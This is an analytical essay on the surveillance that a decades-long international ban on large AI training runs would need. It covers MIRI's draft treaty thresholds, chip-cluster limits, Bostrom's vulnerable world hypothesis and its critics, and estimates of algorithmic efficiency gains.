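# How Much Surveillance a Decades-Long Ban on Dangerous AI Training Would Need

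## What a decades-long ban on AI training would have to watch

A moratorium on AI training is a legal ban, meant to last years or decades, on training artificial intelligence above a set scale or capability. Since 2023, researchers and campaigners have proposed a growing number of international agreements on AI safety, a few of which include such a ban. Proponents of the strictest bans fear that companies will build artificial superintelligence, AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, before anyone knows how to control it. The review described in the forum post *new ai safety treaty paper out* recommends a milder treaty that would permit development above a threshold of computing power only under rigorous oversight.

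Enforcers of a ban would have to know where the capable computers are, who controls them and what they are running. The fewer computers a dangerous training run needs, the more places enforcers would have to check.

### Training, chips and clusters

Most current AI systems are neural networks, programs whose behavior depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. To train a network, a computer passes huge amounts of text, images or other data through it and repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the output. Developers usually begin with a long general stage called pre-training, then use shorter post-training stages to make the model more useful or better at particular tasks.

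Running a trained model, for example to answer a chatbot user's question, is called inference. One answer takes a tiny fraction of the computation that training took, but popular services have so many users that inference takes up most of the world's AI computing (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024, *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*). The same chips can do both jobs, so an inspector who learns only that a data center is busy can't tell whether anyone there is breaking a ban on training.

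Engineers measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single piece of arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers, and training compute is the total number of them that went into a model. (Chip makers also quote operations per second, which is a speed and not a total.) The two are related simply:

training compute = number of chips × operations per second per chip × share of that speed achieved in practice × seconds of running

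A ban on training runs that use a large amount of computation can work by limiting how many chips anyone may run unobserved, because a small number of chips would take a very long time to do that much computation.

AI chips are processors specialized for this arithmetic. Many descend from graphics processors, which were designed to render images. Their computing power is usually measured in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, a data-center chip that the American company Nvidia introduced in 2022. A cluster is a set of AI chips connected to work on one task. Training the most advanced models takes clusters of thousands of chips. Small-scale training uses between one and about a hundred chips, which a small group or one person could buy and house.

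Chips attract regulators because anyone can copy the other ingredients of AI, which are data, algorithms and finished models. Chips are physical objects, and Sastry and colleagues point out that authorities can count them, deny people access to them and detect large collections of them. Very few companies can make advanced chips. Nvidia designs the great majority of AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors that go into them, and the Dutch firm ASML builds all the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that the most advanced chip factories depend on.

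### A draft agreement with numbers in it

The most detailed proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that campaigns for a halt. The paper sets out the full text of a treaty for a coalition that the United States and China would lead.

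The proposed treaty would prohibit any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. For a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer would have to submit the training code, the training data and an estimate of the total compute, then get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site before starting. The run could use only techniques on an approved list. Below 10²² FLOP, people could train what they liked without telling anyone. A separate limit of 10²³ FLOP would cover further training of existing models. Between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Many of them were free to download, and no treaty could recall those copies, though it might stop people from developing them much further.

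These limits are low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so the draft would have outlawed it. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, only asked companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred times the draft's ceiling. A skeptic could fairly object that dozens of models above that ceiling were already in use without catastrophe. Scher and colleagues, who call their numbers best guesses, answer that nobody can predict what scale of training becomes dangerous, and that the same amount of compute produces a more capable model each year, so a ceiling that looks too strict at signing leaves some room for later improvement.

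The most important rule for surveillance is that any set of chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents, which cost around $500,000 in 2025, would have to sit in a declared facility open to inspection. Two standard eight-chip servers would be exempt, but a third in the same building would bring all three under the treaty. To stop owners from declaring one cluster as several smaller ones, the draft counts chips together if they share a location, if they work together over a network, or if the links between them carry more than 25 gigabits per second, faster than an ordinary internet connection. Owners would keep their chips, but some with smaller collections might have to move them into a larger data center and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do.

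Scher and colleagues chose 16 partly by the arithmetic above. Sixteen H100s working at half their top speed, in a fast low-precision number format, reach 10²² FLOP in 7.3 days and 10²⁴ in two years. Scher and colleagues call the two-year run "somewhat impractical", which is fair for a company in a hurry. But under a ban that lasts decades, a patient owner of a legal set of chips could cross the 10²⁴ limit within the first few years. With the algorithms of 2025, the resulting model would be weaker than many already in circulation, but better algorithms might later make the same amount of computation enough to train a dangerous one.

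Most consumer PC hardware has a tenth to a third of the capacity of an H100, according to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft. At that ratio, a single home computer would need roughly one to three years to reach 10²² FLOP, and at least about a century to reach 10²⁴.

Some advocates would go lower than 16. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, and the book's online materials suggest making it illegal for a person to own more than about eight unmonitored H100s. Nine would have cost at least $270,000. Their reasoning is that a limit set too low spoils some interesting projects, while one set too high ends in extinction. Eight H100s would need about two weeks to reach 10²² FLOP and four years to reach 10²⁴, twice as long as 16 would. But the same reasoning would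 support a limit of four chips, or one, just as well as eight, unless it also considered how hard the limit would be to enforce. Scher and colleagues settled on 16 partly because smaller clusters are harder to find, though they allow that the number may have to fall to eight.

### Why decades

Proponents want a long halt because they think AI alignment, the work of making AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend, is a hard scientific problem. The MIRI researchers regard the field as nowhere near ready for superintelligence. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) describe a halt that would last until the field has justified confidence that it can resume without catastrophic risk, which they expect could take decades of research. The draft agreement has no end date. Its drafters suggest conditions for lifting it that include a years-long record of solved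 alignment problems and strong controls on misuse. They concede that a pause of around five years might reduce the risk substantially, but they prefer a long one because nobody knows how much time the work needs.

The main rival view is that AI could do the alignment research itself, in which case a short pause might be enough. Scher and colleagues reply that early systems may be too weak to solve the problem, while stronger ones may be too dangerous to trust with it. This disagreement matters because a five-year ban could probably keep its initial hardware limits, while a thirty-year ban would have to tighten them unless progress in algorithms also stopped. For that reason, Scher and colleagues would also restrict AI research.

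Scher and colleagues would also start early, because a ban on training assumes that the dangerous model does not yet exist. Once it does, anyone with a copy and enough chips can run it, and governments would have to control inference as well as training, which the researchers expect to take more invasive measures. The ban would also have to reach nearly every country. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in six months, and that a pact between the two countries without enforcement elsewhere would hold for perhaps a couple of years.

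No such regime exists as of December 2026. In September, at a Washington summit that produced no major breakthroughs, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents (Wu 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*). They also planned talks for November called the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). *Statement* (Aguirre 2026), from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a halt to the most dangerous AI development, reports that in the same week 22 countries declared at the United Nations that AI must stay under human control, while President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern it.

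At their November meeting in Shenzhen, Trump again opposed global AI rules, while China's president, Xi Jinping, urged the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). A day later, Trump announced that he and Xi had agreed to work out joint safety measures (RIA Novosti, *Трамп сообщил о договоренности с Си Цзиньпином о мерах безопасности в ИИ*, 2026). The only specific commitment was that military AI decisions should involve humans, which Bessent said the two leaders had agreed on (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). None of this limits AI training or provides for counting chips. Congress has also not passed the bill to ban superintelligence described in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026).

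### Four questions and four levels

"Surveillance" covers everything from a meter on a factory wall to a microphone in a bedroom. Its intensity depends on whom the watchers monitor, what they collect, how continuously they collect it, and whether they need grounds to suspect a particular person before they begin.

Surveillance can be extensive in one way and limited in another. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, runs more than 1,400 cameras around the clock without needing to suspect anyone, but it points them at nuclear facilities rather than at the public. A police search of a home is far more intimate, but in most democracies such searches are rare and normally require a judge to agree that there is reason to suspect someone.

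Monitoring for an AI training ban could operate at four levels.

| Level | People under watch | Information collected | Frequency | Prior suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facility monitoring | Operators of declared data centers and chip factories | Chip counts, power use, heat, network activity, declared workloads | Constant | Not needed; inspection is a condition of operating |
| Supplier monitoring | Customers of chip sellers, banks, electricity utilities and network operators | Sales, payments, electricity use, traffic volumes | Companies keep the records anyway; authorities search them | Not needed to scan records; usually needed to enter a building |
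| Device monitoring | Owners of individual computers, including those in homes and offices | What each machine is computing | Constant, or by spot check | Not needed |
| Population-wide monitoring | People in general | Communications, movements, purchases, work | Constant | Not needed |

The draft agreement relies mostly on facility monitoring. It adds supplier monitoring to find undeclared clusters, for instance through chip distributors' sales records. It does not propose device monitoring. The drafters doubt that governments could monitor consumer computers at all, and add that, whether or not it would work, it is "certainly not morally desirable to do so." Sastry and colleagues, who favor regulating compute but take no position on a moratorium, also advise exempting small-scale computing from any controls, to guard against threats such as the loss of personal privacy.

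Both positions are easy to hold while dangerous training needs a large data center. But Scher and colleagues estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of about three each year. Unless governments also halt algorithmic progress, the cluster needed to break a moratorium will keep shrinking, and the authorities will have to watch more people and machines to find it. A ban that begins with inspections of a few companies could therefore come to depend on a kind of surveillance that its designers reject.

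## The philosophical argument: Bostrom's vulnerable world

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (*Global Policy*, 2019), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, makes the best-known argument that governments might one day have to watch everyone. It concerns inventions in general and mentions AI only briefly, but later writers have applied its reasoning to AI. A ban on AI training would face the problem Bostrom describes if small groups ever became able to carry out dangerous training.

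### Easy nukes

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and others have been shades of gray. Nobody has yet drawn a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Bostrom attributes this to luck, since people can't put a ball back after drawing it.

Bostrom's main example is an alternative history of nuclear weapons. In September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are so hard to produce that only nine countries have nuclear weapons. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion by sending an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass.

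Szilard could have tried to keep the discovery secret, but persuading other physicists not to publish would have meant telling them why. The US government could have closed the physics departments, but the many dismissed physicists would have tried to guess the reason. It could have confiscated glass and batteries, but pieces of glass would have remained everywhere. In Bostrom's optimistic version, many cities are destroyed and governments keep control through paid informants, police raids on private homes and constant digital monitoring. In the pessimistic version, societies fight nuclear civil wars until nobody is left who can build a bomb.

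The vulnerable world hypothesis generalizes from this story. It holds that if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless civilization leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means the death of at least 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. The semi-anarchic default condition has three features:

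- States have limited capacity for preventive policing. They can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing illegal things, even things that more than 99 percent of the population strongly opposes.
- The world has limited capacity for global governance. No reliable mechanism makes countries cooperate when they think vital security interests are at stake.
- People and states have diverse motives. Many act largely from self-interest, and a few would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves.

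Bostrom considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to feel confident that it is false. The physicist Michael Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, illustrates why with an imaginary planet that has a carbon dioxide atmosphere and magnesium sand. Ordinary fires can't burn there, so its inhabitants would have no reason to fear fire until they learned enough chemistry to start one. One of them could then light the sand with a little oxygen and a strong spark, and the fire would spread across the planet, because burning magnesium is hot enough to break oxygen out of carbon dioxide.

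### Four kinds of vulnerability

Easy nukes are one of four ways in which Bostrom thinks an invention could devastate civilization.

| Type | Bostrom's example | How the devastation comes about |
|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | Easy nukes | Destruction becomes so easy that a few malicious people can cause it |
| Type 2a | A nuclear arsenal that can destroy the enemy's before it can reply | A few powerful actors gain strong incentives to do something enormously destructive |
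| Type 2b | Global warming several times worse than the real kind | Very many people each gain from doing slight damage, which adds up |
| Type 0 | A physics experiment that unexpectedly destroys the planet | Responsible people go ahead with something that carries a hidden risk |

Whether an invention counts as Type 1 depends on how easy it is to use and how much damage each use does. Bostrom imagines a bomb that five semi-skilled people need a year to build and that destroys part of a city. Civilization might well survive that. If the same team could spend the year making a germ that kills billions, civilization would probably end within a few years, because only one team would have to succeed.

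Type 1 is the one for which Bostrom thinks close surveillance of individuals matters most. Against Type 2a, the world needs a way to bind governments, and better domestic surveillance might even make wars worse by strengthening the states that fight them. Type 2b usually leaves time to punish polluters afterwards, and it does little harm if a few escape. His argument about Type 1 runs roughly like this:

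1. If people keep inventing things, someone may discover a cheap and easy way to cause mass destruction.
2. News of it will spread, and nobody will be able to withdraw the knowledge or the materials quickly.
3. In any large population, a few people will want to use it, whatever happens to them.
4. Threats, persuasion and secrecy will not stop all of these people.
5. The few who go ahead will be enough to devastate civilization.
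6. Civilization will therefore survive only if states can stop almost every attempt in advance, which means watching people closely enough, in every country, to notice their preparations.

Bostrom calls the people in the third step the "apocalyptic residual". Their motives might include ideological hatred, revenge, extortion, delusion or curiosity. He finds it plausible that they make up more than one person in a million, which would be over 8,000 people worldwide.

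The fourth step rules out the gentler remedies. Punishment doesn't deter someone who is willing to die. Secrecy fails when other scientists can make the same discovery. Controlling materials works well for uranium but badly for glass. Education or psychiatric care might shrink the residual, but Bostrom estimates that even halving it would cut the risk from Type 1 inventions by only 5 or 10 percent, because nobody knows in advance how many attackers a new weapon would require. The number could be anywhere from one to thousands, and he treats each factor of ten in that range as about equally likely. Halving the residual saves civilization only if the number required lies between the residual's new size and its old one. If the range spans four factors of ten, the chance of that is about 7.5 percent.

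### Why deterrence fails

Suppose that N people have the means to cause a catastrophe, and that each of them independently tries in a given year with probability p. The chance that one particular person doesn't try is 1 − p, and the chance that nobody tries is (1 − p)^N. So:

chance of at least one attempt in a year = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Over several years, the exponent is N times the number of years. When p is small, an attempt becomes more likely than not after about 0.7 / (N × p) years. The physician John Sotos used this model in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017) to estimate how long a civilization would last once many people could end it.

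| People with the means (N) | Yearly chance that each one tries (p) | Chance of an attempt in one year | Chance within 30 years | Time until an attempt is more likely than not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a million | 0.01% | 0.3% | 6,900 years |
| 10,000 | 1 in a million | 1% | 26% | 69 years |
| 1 million | 1 in a million | 63% | Almost 100% | 8 months |
| 10,000 | 1 in 10 million | 0.1% | 3% | 690 years |
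| 1 million | 1 in 10 million | 10% | 95% | 7 years |
| 1 million | 1 in a billion | 0.1% | 3% | 690 years |

If a hundred people have the means, the world could tolerate the danger for a long time. If a million do, harsh penalties that deterred nine in ten would-be attackers would cut p from one in a million to one in ten million, but the chance of an attempt within thirty years would still be 95 percent.

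The same calculation applies to police who intercept attempts. With a million people and a p of one in a million, they would have to stop all but about one attempt in 3,000 to keep the chance of a successful one below 1 percent over thirty years. With 10,000 people, they could miss one in thirty. With a hundred, they could miss every attempt and still meet the target. Much therefore depends on keeping N small. Controls on uranium do this for nuclear weapons, and controls on chips would do it for AI.

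Sotos tried to estimate N for biotechnology. Almost 180,000 people wrote five or more scientific articles involving genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015, and he uses that count as a rough measure of how many people could exploit a dangerous genetic method. He also imagines a future in which a million hospital workers routinely engineer contagious viruses to treat cancer. Keeping the risk to 1 percent over ten years would then require p to be below one in a billion, which he thinks may be impossible given human nature. He adds that nobody knows whether any measure "short of pervasive and perfect surveillance" could reduce p to zero.

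These figures show how the risk grows, but they aren't predictions, because nobody has measured p. The model also assumes that people act independently, that one success is enough, and that every attempt succeeds, though real plotters often fail. But the people who acquire a weapon are not a random sample of those who could, and p is close to one for someone who acquires it in order to use it.

### The freedom tag

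Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" to show what near-perfect prevention might look like. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, fitted with cameras and microphones that point in all directions. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and sound, and AI programs classify what the wearer's hands are doing and what objects are nearby. If a program detects something suspicious, it sends the feed to a monitoring station, where a "freedom officer" can question the wearer, ask for a better view, or send a drone or the police. People may take the tag off only in places with enough other sensors, which include most buildings and vehicles. Software blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces and names until an investigator needs them. Both software and people watch the officers for abuse. Encryption on home computers would not keep their use hidden, because the cameras would see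 the screen and the keyboard.

The Orwellian name is deliberate. Bostrom says he chose it as a reminder of the full range of uses for such a system.

Bostrom calculates that if the yearly cost fell to about $140 a person, governments could monitor the whole world for less than 1 percent of world output. For the 2019 population, that would have been about $1.1 trillion a year, which was slightly more than 1 percent of world output at market exchange rates and less than 1 percent after adjusting for lower prices in poorer countries. The $140 is a price he supposes the technology might reach, not an estimate of its current cost. It would pay for only a few hours of an officer's time per person in a rich country, so machines would have to do nearly all the watching, and their rate of false alarms would matter a great deal. Bostrom thinks the system could save money overall because it would nearly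 eliminate many ordinary crimes.

Bostrom also lists what could go wrong. Surveillance on this scale could help despots protect themselves from rebellion. It could let a dominant ideology or an intolerant majority control every part of life, so that people with unpopular beliefs or unusual ways of living could no longer go unnoticed. People who thought everything they said was on the record might become guarded and bland. A world government strong enough to impose the system everywhere would be a single point of failure, and if a bad regime captured it, there might be no outside country left to show a better way.

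Despite these dangers, Bostrom sees a problem with waiting until a black ball appears, because the system would take many years to build but a scientific article and a blog post explaining how to misuse its findings might give only days of warning. States could build the system in advance and leave it mostly unused, but he concedes that this would create "turnkey totalitarianism", ready for use by anyone who gained control of it. As a partial safeguard, he suggests "structured transparency", in which several independent parties must agree before the system operates and each official sees only the information needed for a legitimate task. He also mentions a smaller version, in which only people on a list of "individuals of heightened concern" would wear tags.

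Bostrom calls all this a "pro tanto" reason, meaning a reason in favor that others can outweigh, though readers often take it as a recommendation. He says the reason's strength is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. He says almost nothing about how to weigh it against the dangers, and he and van der Merwe again decline to judge the balance in *How vulnerable is the world?* (2021). Both works suggest starting with narrower measures, such as licensing do-it-yourself genetic engineering and limiting DNA synthesis machines to a few closely monitored companies that make DNA to order.

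Bostrom's argument supports only a capacity to suppress acts that a very large majority strongly condemns, such as destroying a city, not a general power to enforce whatever laws a government passes.

### Objections and replies

The most common objection is that hardly anyone wants to destroy civilization, and those who do are seldom competent. The economist Robin Hanson, replying to Bostrom in a 2018 blog post also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, doubts that small groups are becoming more destructive. He says he has yet to see a data series that shows such a trend for guns, bombs, poison, germs, hacking or anything else. He also worries that planning around very unlikely disasters will produce bad policy, and cites the lawyers' saying that "bad cases make bad law".

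Bostrom answers the point about numbers by arguing that even a tiny residual can be fatal, as the calculation above shows. He cites the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda, which both sought nuclear and biological weapons and would probably have used them. The missing trend is harder to answer. Nielsen points out that a dangerous discovery need not follow a trend. Admiral William Leahy, a senior American commander with a background in physics and chemistry, insisted in the 1940s that the atomic bomb would never go off. His mistake shows that experts can miss a black ball, but not that one exists. Hanson's objection therefore doesn't refute the logic of Bostrom's argument, but it makes the first premise less likely and weakens the case for surveillance in proportion.

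Other critics think people could avoid the black balls. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković argues that the urn misrepresents invention, because engineers build each technology on earlier ones rather than drawing blindly. Researchers could therefore map possible technologies, like the "tech tree" in a strategy game, and identify the dangerous branches before anyone reaches them. Bostrom considers it hopeless to give up technological progress in general. Ćirković compares this to thinking a car can't be repaired because it has tens of thousands of parts, when a good mechanic knows roughly which ones tend to fail.

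Bostrom already accepts part of this. He favors "differential technological development", which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, and he would discourage research on enriching uranium with lasers. But he thinks that if destruction remains easier than protection for long periods, this only buys time. Identifying dangerous technologies also doesn't stop anyone who chooses to develop them. A moratorium on AI training is meant to prevent the development of one such technology, and its supporters still have to work out how to stop people who pursue it anyway.

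*Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives another reason to doubt that governments can steer technology well. If the United States or the United Nations banned laser enrichment, companies making fuel for power stations would obey, while North Korea and Iran might carry on. The ban would hold back peaceful uses more than military ones. An AI moratorium could fail in the same way if careful laboratories stopped and careless ones continued in secret. This is a good objection to a ban without enforcement, but it also gives supporters of a ban a reason to want more enforcement.

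The same essay argues that defenses will catch up. Vaccines, protective equipment or stronger immune systems could defeat an engineered germ without surveillance. If every black ball has at least one "antidote" in the urn, drawing more balls at once makes the antidote more likely to arrive in time, and faster progress shortens any dangerous gap. Free and rapid research would then be safer than control. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, made a related case in 2025, which a commenter quotes in the forum discussion *Vitalik's response to AI 2027*. Buterin thinks defenders should "armor the sheep" and spend less effort hunting down every attacker, because universal surveillance can work only if one power dominates the world.

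The weak point in relying on defensive inventions is the assumption that every danger has an antidote. Bostrom's hypothesis concerns inventions for which protection doesn't exist, arrives late or costs too much, and he suspects nuclear explosions may be an example. Even when scientists invent a defense, someone has to deploy it. Sotos notes that doctors facing a new germ would have to detect it, identify it, develop a remedy, test it, manufacture perhaps billions of doses and administer them, all before the germ took hold. An attacker could then move on to a different germ. Another participant in the forum discussion observes that even after Covid-19, governments neither shut down risky virus research nor invested heavily in fast defenses.

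Barnett and Scher likewise think that relying on defense may be hopeless against technologies that are much easier to use as weapons than to defend against. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats the balance between attack and defense as an open question, though it cites one study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biology and that AI may increase it. The balance probably differs from one technology to another, so the option of improving defenses is a good reason to reject surveillance as a universal answer, but it doesn't guarantee that defense would work against any particular black ball.

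The most serious objection is that a global surveillance state could be as devastating as the technologies it is meant to control. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* points out that states caused the events closest to Bostrom's threshold for devastation, including the Mongol conquests and the killings under the Khmer Rouge, who executed nearly 20 percent of Cambodia's people by the essay's figures. A global surveillance state would have to crush dissent to stay in power. It would also have reason to suppress any invention that might upset the social order and to develop dangerous weapons to stay ahead of its subjects. According to the essay, at least 15 percent of the world's people would probably resist such a state, and executing them would meet Bostrom's definition of devastation.

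Ćirković adds that oppression may create the people surveillance is meant to stop. In Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, Ye Wenjie sees Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution, and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. Ćirković proposes that totalitarianism also radicalizes a significant share of the apocalyptic residual in real life. A novel is weak evidence for that, but such an effect could cancel out the benefit of surveillance. If a surveillance system stopped nine in ten attempts, but the resentment it caused made attempts ten times as common, as many would succeed as without it.

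Contrary to what the essay suggests, Bostrom never claims that even a slight belief in his hypothesis justifies watching everyone. The essay quotes him as saying it would be "unacceptable" for even one state to lack the machinery of continuous surveillance, but he was writing about a germ that could kill billions after a single malicious use. He answers the objection that surveillance would bring tyranny by arguing that a well-designed system built in calm times might prevent a frightened government from building a worse one in a crisis. He thinks people in a world where nuclear weapons were easy to make would accept the imprisonment of a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. He also says that even if surveillance made totalitarianism more likely on balance, the risk might be worth taking to avoid devastation.

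Others have looked for designs harder to abuse. Nielsen proposes looking for "provably beneficial surveillance", and Barnett and Scher suggest using AI systems as monitors and then wiping their memories, so that no human sees the private material. Such designs could limit what a dishonest official learns, but they would do less against a government that decided to change the design. Bostrom admits that more study is needed of how likely the safeguards are to work in practice. His reply shows only that surveillance could be the smaller of two dangers. Whether it would be depends partly on how surveillance states have behaved and how long they have lasted.

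### Does illicit AI training fit the argument?

*Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (2024), a master's dissertation, connects Bostrom's idea to AI. It predicts smaller, decentralized models that are easier to train undetected, and warns that these could lead to a "vulnerable world". Bostrom does not use the argument to call for a ban. In a February 2026 interview with Gulan Media, *Professor Nick Bostrom to Gulan*, he called the approach of superintelligence a good thing overall, despite significant risks, including existential ones. He thought AI and biotechnology were "still at least a little bit off" from being able to destroy civilization.

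AI could fit at least three of Bostrom's four types. If an AI system could help its owner kill millions, and anyone could train one at home, that would be Type 1. In a note to the 2019 paper, Bostrom treats a race to build superintelligence as a possible case of Type 2a, because the leading developer may have to choose between launching a system before it is safe and losing the lead to someone more reckless. If a system turned out to be dangerous in a way that its careful makers had failed to foresee, that would be Type 0, which he describes as the limiting case of Type 1, in which no malicious people are required.

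That last possibility greatly enlarges the group the police must worry about. Someone could train a forbidden AI system in the sincere belief that it was safe, whereas nobody sets off a nuclear bomb in a city by honest mistake. Bostrom and two colleagues call this problem the "unilateralist's curse". When many well-meaning people decide separately whether to do something risky, the most optimistic of them is likely to go ahead, even if nearly everyone else thinks it unwise. Sotos's model already allows for this, since his p includes folly and ineptitude as well as hatred.

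The calculation then needs one more number, r, the chance that a forbidden training run ends in catastrophe:

chance of at least one catastrophe in a year = 1 − (1 − p × r)^N

Suppose that 100,000 people have the hardware and the skill. If each has a one-in-a-million chance per year of trying to destroy civilization, the chance of a malicious attempt is about 10 percent a year. Suppose also that one in a thousand of them trains a forbidden model each year to make money, gain prestige or do good, for a total of about 100 illegal runs. Let r be the chance that any given run ends in catastrophe. If r is 1 percent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 63 percent a year, even without malice. If r is one in a million, it is only 0.01 percent. People disagree about the danger of AI largely because they disagree about r, and surveillance cannot resolve that disagreement.

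Well-meaning people are also much easier to deter than the apocalyptic residual, because a researcher who hopes to get rich or win a prize has a lot to lose by going to prison. If penalties deterred 99 in 100 of them, one illegal run a year would remain, and the yearly risk would fall from 63 percent to 1 percent. But a yearly risk of 1 percent adds up to 26 percent over thirty years, and some of the remaining offenders might believe they were saving the world from a worse system that someone else was about to build.

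Bostrom says that whether preventive policing can work depends on how long the dangerous act takes, how visible it is, and whether the police can tell it apart from things they don't want to forbid. If a training run takes several months, inspectors could find it by visiting every few weeks, whereas they would need to watch continuously if it took an afternoon. But forbidden training can look much like ordinary computing from outside, and the people doing it don't need to behave suspiciously in any other way, so a camera around the neck would mostly show someone typing.

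A ban on AI training would also lack the overwhelming public agreement that Bostrom's argument assumes. Almost everyone wants the police to stop people from blowing up cities, but many governments, companies and researchers think advanced AI should go ahead, and Bostrom himself expects it to do good overall. Until that changes, his argument supports surveillance for an AI moratorium less strongly than surveillance against mass murder, even if the two would prevent equally bad outcomes.

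While the most advanced training still needs large clusters, controlling chips is a workable alternative to watching people. For now, AI chips are more like enriched uranium than window glass, but that will remain true only while small collections of ordinary hardware are too weak to train anything dangerous.

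## Projections of how small a dangerous training run could become

How long small collections of chips stay too weak to train anything dangerous depends mostly on algorithmic progress. Suppose that a capability takes C₀ operations to train today, and that better methods divide this requirement by a factor a every year. Then:

compute needed after t years = C₀ / aᵗ

If the number of operations needed to train a dangerous system starts at C₀ and falls by a factor of a each year, a set of chips that can supply B operations becomes sufficient after log(C₀ / B) / log(a) years. If a is 3, the requirement falls to a third after one year, a ninth after two and about one 59,000th after ten. Nobody knows C₀, and estimates of a differ widely.

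### How fast the requirement falls

The best-known estimate of algorithmic progress comes from a 2024 paper by Anson Ho and colleagues, who analyzed hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023 and counted only pre-training. In December 2025, Ho and other colleagues published a higher estimate, based on newer models' scores on many benchmarks (standard tests). Aaron Scher, the lead author of the draft agreement, found even faster progress in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). Ho reviewed the evidence in February 2026 in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends.

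| Estimate | Basis | a | Range given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Models from 2012 to 2023, pre-training only | 3 | 1.5 to 64 |
| Ho and colleagues, December 2025 | Newer models, mostly pre-training | 6 | 2 to 50 |
| MIRI, December 2025 | Models from 2023 to 2025, including post-training | 16 or 60, depending on the method of averaging | 2 to 200, around a personal forecast of 20 |
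| Epoch AI newsletter, February 2026 | Ho's judgment of all the evidence | 10 | 2 to 50 |

Peter Barnett of MIRI cites a range of 3 to 60 in *The Closing Window* (2026). The figure of 3 is best read as historical, since it describes a period that ended in 2023 and leaves out post-training.

All these estimates are based on limited data. Companies often keep their training compute secret, and some tune their models to do well on benchmarks. Ho's 2024 paper also assumed that every laboratory had equally good methods at any given time, which he now calls clearly false. He says his best guess of 10 could change from day to day.

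Scher's method can give unstable results. For each score on an index of ten benchmarks, he tracked the least compute any model had used to reach it and measured how quickly that record fell. At one score it fell by a factor of 2 a year, and at another by a factor of nearly 30,000. A commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* argued that such a spread makes the method unreliable. Scher agreed that nobody should trust the exact numbers, but pointed out that most of the estimates were well above a factor of 3 a year. The commenter accepted that 3 was too low for the kind of progress Scher was measuring.

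Scher measured how quickly developers catch up to a level of capability that someone else has already reached. Catch-up is fast partly because of distillation, in which developers train a small model on the output of a larger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 percent of the larger model's capabilities with 3 percent of the training compute that model had used. If a moratorium worked, there would be no dangerous model to distill, so the highest estimates probably overstate how fast the danger would spread. They would be more relevant if someone trained such a model before the ban or in secret, and it leaked.

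### Whether small projects share the gains

Some of the measured progress might be available only to developers with enormous budgets. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), using small transformers, the type of neural network behind most current language models. They removed improvements one at a time and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same accuracy. Together, the improvements they tested made training only 7.9 times as efficient as with the LSTM, an older type of network. Adding published estimates for improvements they could not test brought the total to about 76 times, compared with the gain of about 22,000 times between 2012 and 2023 implied by Ho's 2024 estimate.

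Gundlach and colleagues think most of the gap comes from improvements that help more as training runs get larger. In their experiments, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with compute. When they extrapolated to a typical large training run of 2023, about 10²² FLOP, they estimated a total gain of 3,360 times, or about 2.1 times a year. Most of that gain came from the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of data.

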